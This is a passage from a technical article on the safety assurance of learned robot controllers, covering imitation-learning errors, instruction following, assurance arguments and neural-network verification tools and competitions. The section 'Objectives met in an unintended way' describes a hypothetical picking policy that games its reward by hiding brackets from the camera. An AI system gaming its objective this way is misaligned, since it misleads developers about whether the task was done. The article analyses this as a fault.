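The proof also requires an expert who can judge every situation the arm reaches, and enough rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, so a 500-step pick would need hundreds, even with unlimited data in each round. Finally, the proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A deep network's loss generally isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so for current robot policies the theorem gives good reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it.

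According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for people to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe state and hands control back once it is safe. Both methods require letting an imperfect policy make mistakes, on real equipment or in a simulator. The new data cover only the mistakes the arm made during those rounds, so they don't help with the oily brackets that arrive in spring.

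### When actions are continuous

Ross and Bagnell's ε is the fraction of steps on which the policy's action differs from the expert's. That works for a video game with a few buttons. But a robot's action is a list of positions or speeds, and a network will practically never match the expert's numbers exactly, so ε is about 1 and the bound is useless. Theorists therefore measure the distance between the two actions instead.

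Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that for some tasks, the ratio of a learned controller's error in use to its error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and consistent and the physical system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two different physical systems, so the learner can't tell which one it is controlling. Any policy that imitates the expert closely makes one of the two unstable.

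The result applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory and use either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. Many current robot policies fall outside these conditions because they output actions in chunks or use diffusion. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. But if the physical system is unstable, there are tasks on which every method that learns only from the expert's recordings fails in this way.

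Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. They argue that a robot with a fast motor loop often counts as stable, because the loop keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. For less stable systems, they add small random disturbances during the expert's demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require anyone to keep correcting the learned policy.

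Making fewer decisions may not be why chunks help in practice. A policy with 50-step chunks makes only ten decisions in a 500-step pick, which is commonly thought to help by giving it fewer chances to make a mistake. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 90 simulated tasks in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* A policy that made a new decision at every step, but based it on a slightly old image, did at least as well as one with chunks. They conclude that chunks do reduce compounding error, but not because the policy makes fewer decisions.

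Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured how an error changes after it occurs. In twelve simulated tasks, Goyal altered one action by about the size of a policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and followed the deviation for 24 steps. Depending on the task and the source of the actions, the deviation grew at a rate that would at least double it in 3 to 31% of the states. It shrank at a comparable rate in no more than 6%, and did neither clearly in the rest. Letting the policy react after each step often stopped the growth but rarely made the deviation shrink.

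Errors grew mostly in the first few steps and then levelled off. On one lifting task, the share of growing errors was 70% when Goyal measured over eight steps and 21% over 24. So these simulations don't show errors growing exponentially for a whole task, or the steady damping that Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for chunks needs.

### Objectives met in an unintended way

A policy can also do what training rewarded and still do the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, and Billard and colleagues point out that success depends on knowing how to define that score. Suppose the developers of the bin-picking cell give a point for every bracket that disappears from the camera's view of the bin. The arm can earn points by putting brackets in trays, or by pushing them under the rim where the camera can't see them. If pushing is faster,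 training will favour it, and the policy will still do very well on a test that uses the same score.

A control system can learn a strategy that doesn't match what the developers wanted, even if the program contains no mistake. Mattiuzzo and colleagues treat this as a new kind of fault for machine safety.

Imitation learning can go wrong in the same way. If the left tray was in the same place in every recording, two policies have the same training loss. One finds the tray in the image and moves to it. The other moves to that fixed place whenever the instruction mentions the left tray. Because their losses are equal, training does not favor the first policy.

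In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy on a UR5e, an industrial arm from Universal Robots. After 400 demonstrations in one layout, the policy succeeded in 40 of 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 with a reworded instruction. It succeeded in only 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions, and in 4 of 20 with two objects swapped. They then trained a policy on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, with paired examples in which the same instruction called for different motions. This policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with new positions and in 37 of 40 in the familiar layout. More demonstrations of the original kind would probably not have achieved this. In a simulated version, even when the policy was trained on all the original data instead of a quarter of it, success was at least 34 points lower on swapped objects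 or changed tasks than on familiar ones.

### New instructions

A worker can type an order to a vision-language-action model that nobody has given before. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues asked π0.5 to put a plate on a cabinet, although the demonstrations had shown a bowl being put there. The arm picked up the bowl instead and placed it neatly on the cabinet.

In 381 simulated trials with altered instructions or scenes, the robot arm carried out a familiar task or a mixture of familiar tasks in 69%. It did what the new situation required, or nearly so, in 27%, and the other 4% ended in incoherent motion. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the current task with one from another task, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none without the replacement.

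Fei and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that such models tend to ignore language altogether. One of their policies did about as well on a group of object-picking tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they named a different target object, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that in newer models the instruction does have an effect, but it selects one of the motions from training even when none of them fits. The two groups tested different models, so both may be right.

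This is partly good news for the bin-picking cell. If most wrong motions resemble demonstrated ones, an engineer can study the demonstrations to get a fair idea of where the arm might go. But the engineer can't list which wording, in front of which bin, will set off which motion. The worker also gets little warning, because an arm smoothly carrying out the wrong instruction looks just like one carrying out the right one.

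### People and other machines

The arm's actions also change what its camera shows next. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, identify this feedback as a fundamental difference between robots and systems that process fixed collections of text or images. A person working at the bench is also part of this loop and adapts to the arm. For example, a worker who notices that the arm hesitates over tangled brackets may start reaching in to separate them. The camera then regularly shows a hand among the brackets, a scene the developers never recorded, even though the policy has not changed.

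An update to another machine can also cause a distribution shift for the picking arm. If a second learned arm fills the bin, it may start to leave the brackets in neat rows or tight clumps after a software update. Testing each arm separately would not reveal the shift.

A learned strategy can also change how often people need protection. Mattiuzzo and colleagues discuss a laser cutting machine that uses machine learning to improve how it removes cut parts from a metal sheet. Guards keep people away from the moving machinery, but someone has to go in when a part gets stuck. The risk assessment therefore includes an assumed frequency for these entries, which the learned strategy must not exceed. In the bin-picking cell, a policy that jams ten times as often makes the worker reach into the bin ten times as often, even if every motion stays within its speed limit.

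### Incidents

A robot's unexpected movement does not prove that learning was the cause. For example, the arm that started moving when a sensor was cleaned was following a programmed path, so that accident does not show how learned controllers fail.

The two loose cables in Kim and colleagues' production run trace back to a learned component, but neither fault involved a dangerous motion. Chen and colleagues' misplaced bowl is an established case of a learned policy producing the wrong motion, but it happened only in simulation.

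Factories probably have few records on the largest policies so far. Kube and colleagues checked 324 of these policies against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model for most of the checking, and found that even the best met only a fraction of the criteria.

Investigators may also struggle to establish the cause of an accident. Mattiuzzo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that designers of complex learned systems had often been unable to explain satisfactorily, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did. Unless the robot cell logged enough data to replay the run, an investigator may never be able to tell whether the cause was an error in the learned policy, a slipping brake or a fault in the ordinary program.

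## The argument that unlisted states make a robot impossible to assure

If investigators can't always explain a learned controller's behaviour after an accident, vouching for it beforehand looks harder still. Some people conclude that nobody can do it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To assure a robot, engineers must define the states of its control system in advance.
2. Nobody can define the states of a learned controller in advance.
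3. So nobody can assure a robot that has a learned controller.

To assure a robot is to give good reason to believe, before anyone works next to it, that it is safe enough. A robot can be safe enough without being harmless, because ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context. The argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Both premises depend on whether "define" means giving a list or giving a rule.

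### Counting the states

If defining the states means listing them, the second premise is true. The arm alone has 2.2 quadrillion joint positions (360⁶), and camera images add far more states. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255, which allows about 10^362,500 different images. If the bin-picking policy keeps three recent images, its memory can hold any of about 10^1,087,500 combinations.

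Learning contributes little to these numbers. A conventional arm has just as many joint positions, and a conventional program that stores three camera images has just as many possible memory states. In a frozen controller, the learned parameters add nothing to the count because their values are fixed between updates.

Engineers can also reason about a huge number of states at once. For example, one line of a program might replace any speed command above 250 millimetres per second with 250. A 64-bit command has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and anyone who reads the line can see that it works for all of them. A rule can define the bin-picking controller's states too, as any combination of one of its operating modes, three images and the parameters in the installed file. This definition covers every state, but it is no use for predicting what the arm will do in any of them.

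A better version of the second premise is therefore that nobody can write down in advance, in terms another person can check, how a learned controller behaves across all its states. Nobody can even write a rule for which images matter. Nearly all of the 10^362,500 images look like television static, and no one knows how to describe in pixel values the ones that show a hand among brackets. If someone did, developers could have programmed the rule instead of training a network.

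### Five problems in a technical report

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, with identical text. Clause 9.2 sets out five problems in verifying and validating systems trained on data.

One problem is that the robot has no written specification, so someone verifying its grasp of a bent bracket has little to check against. An auditor also can't trace a motion back to a written requirement such as "approach the part from above", because that requirement exists only as a tendency in the recorded picks.

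Developers also can't separate one safety measure in a learned policy from the rest. In conventional software, engineers usually give each risk its own countermeasure and design the countermeasures not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one alone. But suppose a developer adds pictures of gloved hands to a robot's training data so that the policy learns to hold back. Training then changes the same parameters that determine how the arm grasps a dark bracket. This may weaken what the policy learned from earlier pictures, and nobody can test the effect of the new ones by itself.

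Test coverage is limited for a related reason. Testers usually design some tests from the task description and others from the structure of the program. In ordinary software the two partly match. If the task description distinguishes full trays from empty ones, the program probably has a branch for each, and two tests will exercise both. A typical network has no such branches. Every image goes through the same multiplications, so a single image can exercise every line of code, and running all the code shows almost nothing about whether the network handles other images correctly.

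The drafters also list unpredictability, although they note that the algorithm is deterministic. Unpredictability makes tests that rely on inspecting the code less useful. The last problem is drift, a distribution shift that develops over years of use. Developers can retrain the model, but updating safety-related software takes a lot of work, and the drafters want them to plan for updates from the earliest design stages.

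These are reasons the work is hard, and the next clause of the report suggests ways to do it. One of its test criteria is whether the data give "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training", which sounds much like the first premise. Two pages later, the report calls it infeasible to prepare correct answers for testing all outcomes, which sounds like the second. But it doesn't conclude that assurance is impossible. It bases the amount of test data on how much the risk has to fall and how complex the operating domain is, which makes "complete coverage" a statistical target. It also adds scrutiny of how developers built the system.

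TR 5469 is also only guidance with no requirements, as Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, though courts may still take it as evidence of good professional practice. Ladkin objects that the report describes AI as an algorithm that queries a model, for example to make a prediction. This doesn't fit a feedback controller, whose output is a command to the motors. Ladkin does agree that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, can't handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse.

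Engineers have nonetheless flown such software. In the early 2000s NASA tested a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after damage. Ladkin quotes two researchers who say the software was verified over "an exhaustive state space" by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random sampling. Sampling can't cover every state of an aircraft, so "exhaustive" presumably meant the whole range of conditions. NASA also had a pilot on board and flew over largely empty desert, so it did not depend on the verification alone.

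### What the theorems leave open

Two mathematical results seem to prove the second premise. The first is about hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. A robot arm is a hybrid system because it swings smoothly until the scanner triggers a stop, and then the controller switches to braking. In the 1990s Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every hybrid system and every forbidden state, whether the system can reach that state. The proof uses hybrid systems that imitate computer programs, for instance by storing a count *n* as a distance of 1/2ⁿ. An algorithm that decided reachability for all of them could also decide whether any given program ever halts, and no algorithm can do that.

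The theorem shows that no single method can settle the question for every hybrid system. Engineers may still be able to settle it for a particular robot, and Henzinger and colleagues identified restricted classes of system for which an algorithm exists. A method can also be useful even if it is sometimes inconclusive, as when an over-approximation contains some forbidden states. The theorem also applies to robots that don't use learning. A conventional arm with several modes is a hybrid system, so if undecidability made assurance impossible, factories could never have assured such arms.

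The second result is about the network alone. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input makes such a network violate its specification. Running the network on a given input shows whether that input causes a violation, but no known method can quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, for every network.

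A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* variables that can be true or false and *m* clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Soltanalian turns each clause into four ReLU units and uses 1 for true and 0 for false. Three units add 1/3 for each true entry in the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true entry after the first. A clause with *k* true entries therefore contributes

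*k*/3 − max(0, (*k* − 1)/3),

which is 1/3 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher total than the best choice of zeros and ones. So the output can reach *m*/3 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Soltanalian proved that, given a standard assumption, adding a little random noise to every parameter doesn't make the problem easy in general. The difficulty is therefore not limited to networks whose parameters have exact values that training would be unlikely to produce. But the theorem concerns the worst networks someone could construct, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The bin-picking policy may or may not be hard to verify.

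Current verification tools are a more immediate obstacle. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many of these tools handle only fairly small networks of simple design, whereas the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. An engineer who can't verify such a policy today is limited by the tools, which may improve, rather than by either theorem.

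### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For an engineer, how fast the work grows matters more than whether a problem is NP-complete. The simplest exact method divides the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly, and checks each region. According to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, the number of regions can grow as

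*n*^((ℓ − 1)*d*)

for a network with ℓ layers, *d* inputs and at most *n* units in each hidden layer. A toy network with six joint angles as inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has ℓ = 3, which gives 100¹², or 10²⁴. Froese and colleagues proved that this method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

That hypothesis dates from 1999. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed ε above zero. It is now known to be false. OpenAI released a faster algorithm on 26 October 2026 and Anthropic released another later that month, as Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recounts. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

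2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. Froese and colleagues' proof that nobody can do much better than checking the regions has therefore lost its basis, and with it goes one ground for assuming that exact verification must take exponential time.

Verification hasn't become any quicker, though. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than any computer could store. The speed-up also carries over to other problems only if translating them into 3-SAT adds few variables. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), translations that need about *n* log *n* variables are already too large.

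An exponential running time, or something very close to it, also remains plausible. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. Molter describes another replacement hypothesis, proposed by Szeider, that would again rule out much faster algorithms for the problem from which Froese and colleagues derived their bound. One of Froese and colleagues' results doesn't depend on the 1999 hypothesis. It shows, under a separate standard assumption, that no exact method can have a running time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of inputs. So there is no general guarantee that verification will be quick, even for a robot with few sensors.

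### Defining what must not happen

The first premise is a poor description of how engineers assure conventional robots. In the definition that ISO/IEC use, each safety function exists "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The engineers start from that event, such as crushed fingers at the rim of the bin. They then define the states in which it could happen and show that the robot doesn't enter them. If *R* is the set of reachable states and *F* the set of forbidden ones, they have to show that

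*R* ∩ *F* = ∅,

meaning that the two sets have no state in common. They don't need to know every state in *R* for this.

Researchers who prove properties of software use the same pattern. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves around an office building and must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. This requirement can be written in one line of logic and covers journeys of any length.

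For the bin-picking cell, one forbidden set might contain every state in which a person is within reach and some point on the arm is moving faster than 250 millimetres per second. These two conditions cover infinitely many states. If the scanner and a speed limiter reliably keep the robot out of those states, it doesn't matter for this hazard which bracket the policy chooses or how many images it could have received.

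Standards bodies faced a similar problem when software replaced hard-wired circuits in safety functions. Programs had far more states than circuits, and nobody solved the problem by listing those states. ISO/IEC describe how the focus of functional safety shifted to systematic failures.

### Forbidden states that resist definition

Defenders of the argument can reply that the list of forbidden states for a conventional robot was short only because its program ruled out so much else. No engineer wrote "the arm must not throw brackets" for a conventional cell, because the program contained no throwing motion. A learned policy might open the gripper mid-swing. If the gripper is moving horizontally at two metres per second, one metre above the floor, the bracket lands about 90 centimetres away, possibly beyond any boundary the engineers drew around the arm. A vision-language-action model makes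 the problem worse, because a worker can order tasks that no risk assessment covered. The less engineers know about what the controller will do, the more forbidden states they have to think of, and they can't be sure they have thought of them all.

Some of these states are also hard to describe in terms that a machine can check. Suppose the brackets come out of a press with one sharp edge, and the arm must never hold that edge towards a person. Engineers would have to decide what counts as sharp, and at what angle and distance the edge counts as held towards someone. The cell would have to detect how the bracket sits in the gripper and where the worker's face and hands are, but its laser scanner measures only the worker's distance.

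| Forbidden state | Can engineers write the rule? | What must the cell detect? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves too fast near a person | Yes | Joint speeds and the person's distance |
| Arm holds a sharp edge towards a person | Roughly, with a model of each part | The edge, its direction and the person's body |
| Robot pours acid into a base | Yes, from a list of dangerous combinations | What each container holds |
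| Robot fits or sorts the wrong part | Yes, if the order names the part | Which part is in the gripper |

Billard and colleagues argue that a laboratory robot needs an explicit model of what happens when an acid and a base mix. The pouring motion can be identical in a harmless case and a dangerous one, so a limit on the motion can't prevent the dangerous case without also preventing the harmless one.

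Engineers can often deal with a vague hazard by forbidding more than necessary. Let *H* be the set of hazardous states, and choose a larger set *F* with a simple boundary, so that *H* ⊆ *F*. A robot that never enters *F* never enters *H*. For the sharp edge, the engineers could forbid the arm from moving any bracket while a person is within half a metre. The arm would then also stop for brackets whose sharp edge points away from the worker, which would slow production.

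A crude limit can cover hazards that nobody thought of. If the arm never moves faster than 250 millimetres per second, a bracket dropped from one metre travels only about 11 centimetres sideways, even if nobody considered that the arm might throw it. Moving objects usually need energy to hurt a bystander, so limits on speed and force reduce many dangers at once.

Limits on position, speed and force don't prevent the arm from sorting a part wrongly. For example, two brackets may look alike when only one can carry a heavy load. If the arm puts the weak one in the tray for strong ones, someone may later use it to hang a hoist, even though every position, speed and force during the pick was normal. The simplest set of forbidden states *F* that includes this mistake is "the arm puts a bracket in the tray", and forbidding that would stop the cell from doing its job. Some component has to identify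 the part instead. A scale might work if the two brackets differ in weight. If the only practical option is a neural network that looks at the part, the safety of the hoist still depends on a learned component.

A clear rule also does little good if the machine can't recognise when it is about to break it. Kim and colleagues' production cell lost two cable connections because the learned check misjudged whether they were fully seated, even though "fully seated" was easy to define. Ladkin recounts how, in March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its designers knew that it must not hit pedestrians, and its sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking system in favour of its own, which did not brake until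 a fraction of a second before the collision.

Researchers have tried to extract missing specifications from recordings of a system's behaviour. Manganaris and colleagues report that this remains intractable for the full version of a common specification language. Recordings are also finite, so they can't directly show that a requirement holds for ever. A recording of a thousand safe picks would probably contain no sign that throwing brackets is forbidden, because it would include no throws.

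With this reply, the argument therefore holds for some hazards and some robots. It is strong for a general-purpose robot that handles unfamiliar objects on request, because much of the danger depends on what the objects are and what people will do with them. But it is weak for a cell that sorts two known brackets beside one worker, where most of the danger to that worker comes from a moving arm.

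### Would regulators demand predictable behaviour?

In their 2025 roadmap for AI in robotics, Billard and colleagues expect most future robots to work in safety-critical settings, such as near people. They write that no regulatory agency would approve such robots "unless their behavior can be predicted" and they meet performance guarantees. Engineers would also need to be able to explain and correct failures. Billard and colleagues consider this currently infeasible for deep learning without an explicit model.

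This is a forecast, and they cite no law or ruling for it. How hard the requirement would be to meet depends on what a regulator would want engineers to predict. Even a conventional arm guided by a camera would fail if they had to predict every motion, because its next motion depends on how the brackets fall. But engineers could show that the arm always stays within stated limits of speed, force and position without predicting each pick.

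Billard and colleagues' proposals fit the second reading better. They want developers to combine learning with control methods that have provable guarantees, and to give robots explicit models of their actions' effects. They see unpredictable failures as a reason not to rely on learning alone. The three-step argument goes further, since it would rule out any robot with a learned controller, whatever engineers built around it.

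ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that some functional-safety standards explicitly forbid AI in safety-related systems. Under such a rule, a neural network in the bin-picking cell can choose which bracket to pick up, but it is not allowed to decide when the arm has to stop for the worker.

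## Computing which states a learned controller can reach

The speed limiter in the bin-picking cell bounds the gripper's motion without accounting for the policy, so the bound is crude. Engineers can get a tighter bound by analysing the network's parameters, and for small networks they can now do this with near-mathematical certainty. They start with a single decision by the network and then follow the robot over many decisions.

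### Bounding one network

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network's outputs have a given property for every input in a set. The set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. The box might hold every arm position within one degree of a given pose, and the property might be that the commanded speed stays below 250 millimetres per second. Testing a million points in the box would still leave the points between them unchecked.

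Take a network with one input and two ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and output zero otherwise:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for *x* between 0 and 1.

Up to *x* = 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so *y* = *x*. Beyond that, both units rise together, so *y* stays at 0.5. The true range of *y* is therefore [0, 0.5].

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which passes only a lower and an upper limit from unit to unit. The first unit's output lies in [0, 1] and the second's in [0, 0.5], so the computed range for their difference is [0 − 0.5, 1 − 0], or [−0.5, 1]. This range contains every possible difference but is three times too wide. A difference of −0.5 would require *x* = 0 at the first unit and *x* = 1 at the second, and interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same *x*.

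Splitting the box at 0.5 solves part of the problem. On the left half, intervals give exactly [0, 0.5]. On the right half they still give [0, 1], because they subtract [0, 0.5] from [0.5, 1]. A verifier that keeps the linear expressions does better. On the right half the first unit outputs *x* and the second *x* − 0.5, so

*y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5,

and the two halves together give the true range.

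A verifier can also keep linear expressions without splitting, by enclosing the bent curve of a ReLU unit between two straight lines. Over the whole box, the second unit's output is at most 0.5*x* and at least α(*x* − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines gives

0.5*x* ≤ *y* ≤ *x* − α(*x* − 0.5).

The left side is never below 0. The right side can reach 1 if α = 0 but only 0.5 if α = 1, and 0.5 is the exact bound. Good slopes are harder to guess in a large network, so the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for them by gradient ascent, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

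Even with the best slopes, the computed range can be wider than the true one. If the first unit is ReLU(*x* − 0.25) instead, both units bend inside the box and affect *y* in opposite directions. The true range of *y* is then [0, 0.25], but the tightest range these lines can give is [−0.125, 0.375]. Splitting the box once, at *x* = 0.5, gives the true range.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole box. If the bounds satisfy the property, the property is proved. Otherwise the verifier searches for a counterexample, an actual input that violates the property. If it finds none, it splits the box, or splits the problem into two cases according to whether one undecided ReLU unit outputs a positive value or zero. It then bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and splits the rest again.

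The number of splits needed depends on the bounds used. Proving *y* ≤ 0.6 for the first network with plain intervals requires pieces no wider than 0.1 on the right half of the box. Plain intervals cannot prove *y* ≤ 0.5 with any number of pieces, but linear bounds prove it without splitting. Fifty undecided units could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, but tight bounds often let a verifier discard most of them early.

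The search ends with a proof, a counterexample or an expired time limit. Engineers can also search only for counterexamples, which is called falsification. This is quicker and finds real faults, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

### The competition for single networks

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. In the regular track, the main part of the 2026 contest, the average time limit ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to 20 minutes for the largest image network.

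The contest has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with a total of 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple tool settled 46% of the problems, so many of them were easy.

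The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
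| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, checking a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. Several tools now prove or disprove many of the same properties in a few seconds. The competition also includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

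A problem counts as settled even when the tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property. All 36 results on the traffic-sign benchmark were counterexamples.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. False proofs are hard to detect on this benchmark because its designers removed problems for which they found a counterexample. Since ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

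Some of the trouble comes from rounding, because most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the installed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues warn that the verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit can depend on numerical details of how a computer runs the network. They want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would help a safety assessor more than a higher score for the tool.

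### Closing the loop

A proof about one pass through the network covers one decision. The arm's next position depends on that decision, and the next decision depends on that position. Write *s* for the physical state, *f* for the robot's equations of motion over one control step, and suppose for now that the sensors measure *s* exactly. Then

*s*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₖ, π(*s*ₖ)).

The verifier starts with a set *S*₀ of possible initial states. It bounds the actions that the network can output anywhere in *S*₀, computes a set *S*₁ that contains every state those actions can lead to, and repeats this from *S*₁. If neither these sets nor the states the robot could pass through between control steps overlap the forbidden set *F*, the robot can't reach a forbidden state within the period analysed.

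The difficulty is that each set is a little too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the gripper is up to one millimetre from its target, on either side. At each step the controller moves it back by half its offset *d*, so

*d*ₖ₊₁ = *d*ₖ − 0.5*d*ₖ = 0.5*d*ₖ.

After ten steps the gripper is within a thousandth of a millimetre of the target. But interval arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it adds an offset in [−1, 1] to a correction in [−0.5, 0.5] to give [−1.5, 1.5]. The interval grows by half at every step, and after ten steps the method guarantees only that the gripper is within 58 millimetres of the target, which is too loose to be useful.

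Linear bounds keep the connection between offset and correction. If the verifier shows that the correction always lies within ε of −0.5*d*, the largest possible offset *r* obeys

*r*ₖ₊₁ ≤ 0.5*r*ₖ + ε,

and settles at no more than 2ε. With a general factor *c* in place of 0.5, the error settles at ε/(1 − *c*) if *c* is below 1. If *c* is above 1, it grows exponentially. At *c* = 1.1, the starting uncertainty is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The factor depends partly on whether the controller pulls the robot back towards its path, and partly on how much of that pull the verifier's bounds can capture.

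The equations of motion need similar treatment, because they contain sines, products of speeds and other curved functions. Many tools use Taylor models, which describe each state variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that certainly contains the remaining error. For a joint angle *q* within 0.1 radians of zero, for example,

sin *q* = *q* − *q*³/6 + *e*, where |*e*| is less than one ten-millionth.

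A Taylor model expresses the later state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval, and only the interval loses information about how the two states are related. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with a Taylor model of the robot, which preserves this information through a full cycle of the control loop.

Splitting also helps here, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a smaller box. But cutting each of 12 state variables into ten pieces would produce a trillion boxes, so tools split only the variables that matter most.

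### Closed-loop results

A separate yearly contest, ARCH-COMP, tests tools on the full loop. The 2026 edition ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, including pendulums, a drone and a simplified mobile robot. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the controllers as fairly simple, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The physical systems had at most 12 state variables.

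The benchmarks include 23 problems, counting each variant separately. For 21 of them, at least one tool settled the problem as stated, with a proof in 14 cases and a counterexample in seven. The solved problems were essentially the same as in 2025, though the tool JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

Run times varied widely. The drone has 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. The tools had to prove that it reaches a given height and stays there within a five-second flight. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove it only with the range of each uncertain starting value cut to a hundredth of its original width.

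For one benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, the proof has to cover ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps. A policy that issues 100 actions a second takes as many steps in a five-second pick. Only CORA produced a proof, and only after the starting range of each of four variables was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original box of starting states. In the other unsolved problem, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", much like the gripper's interval above.

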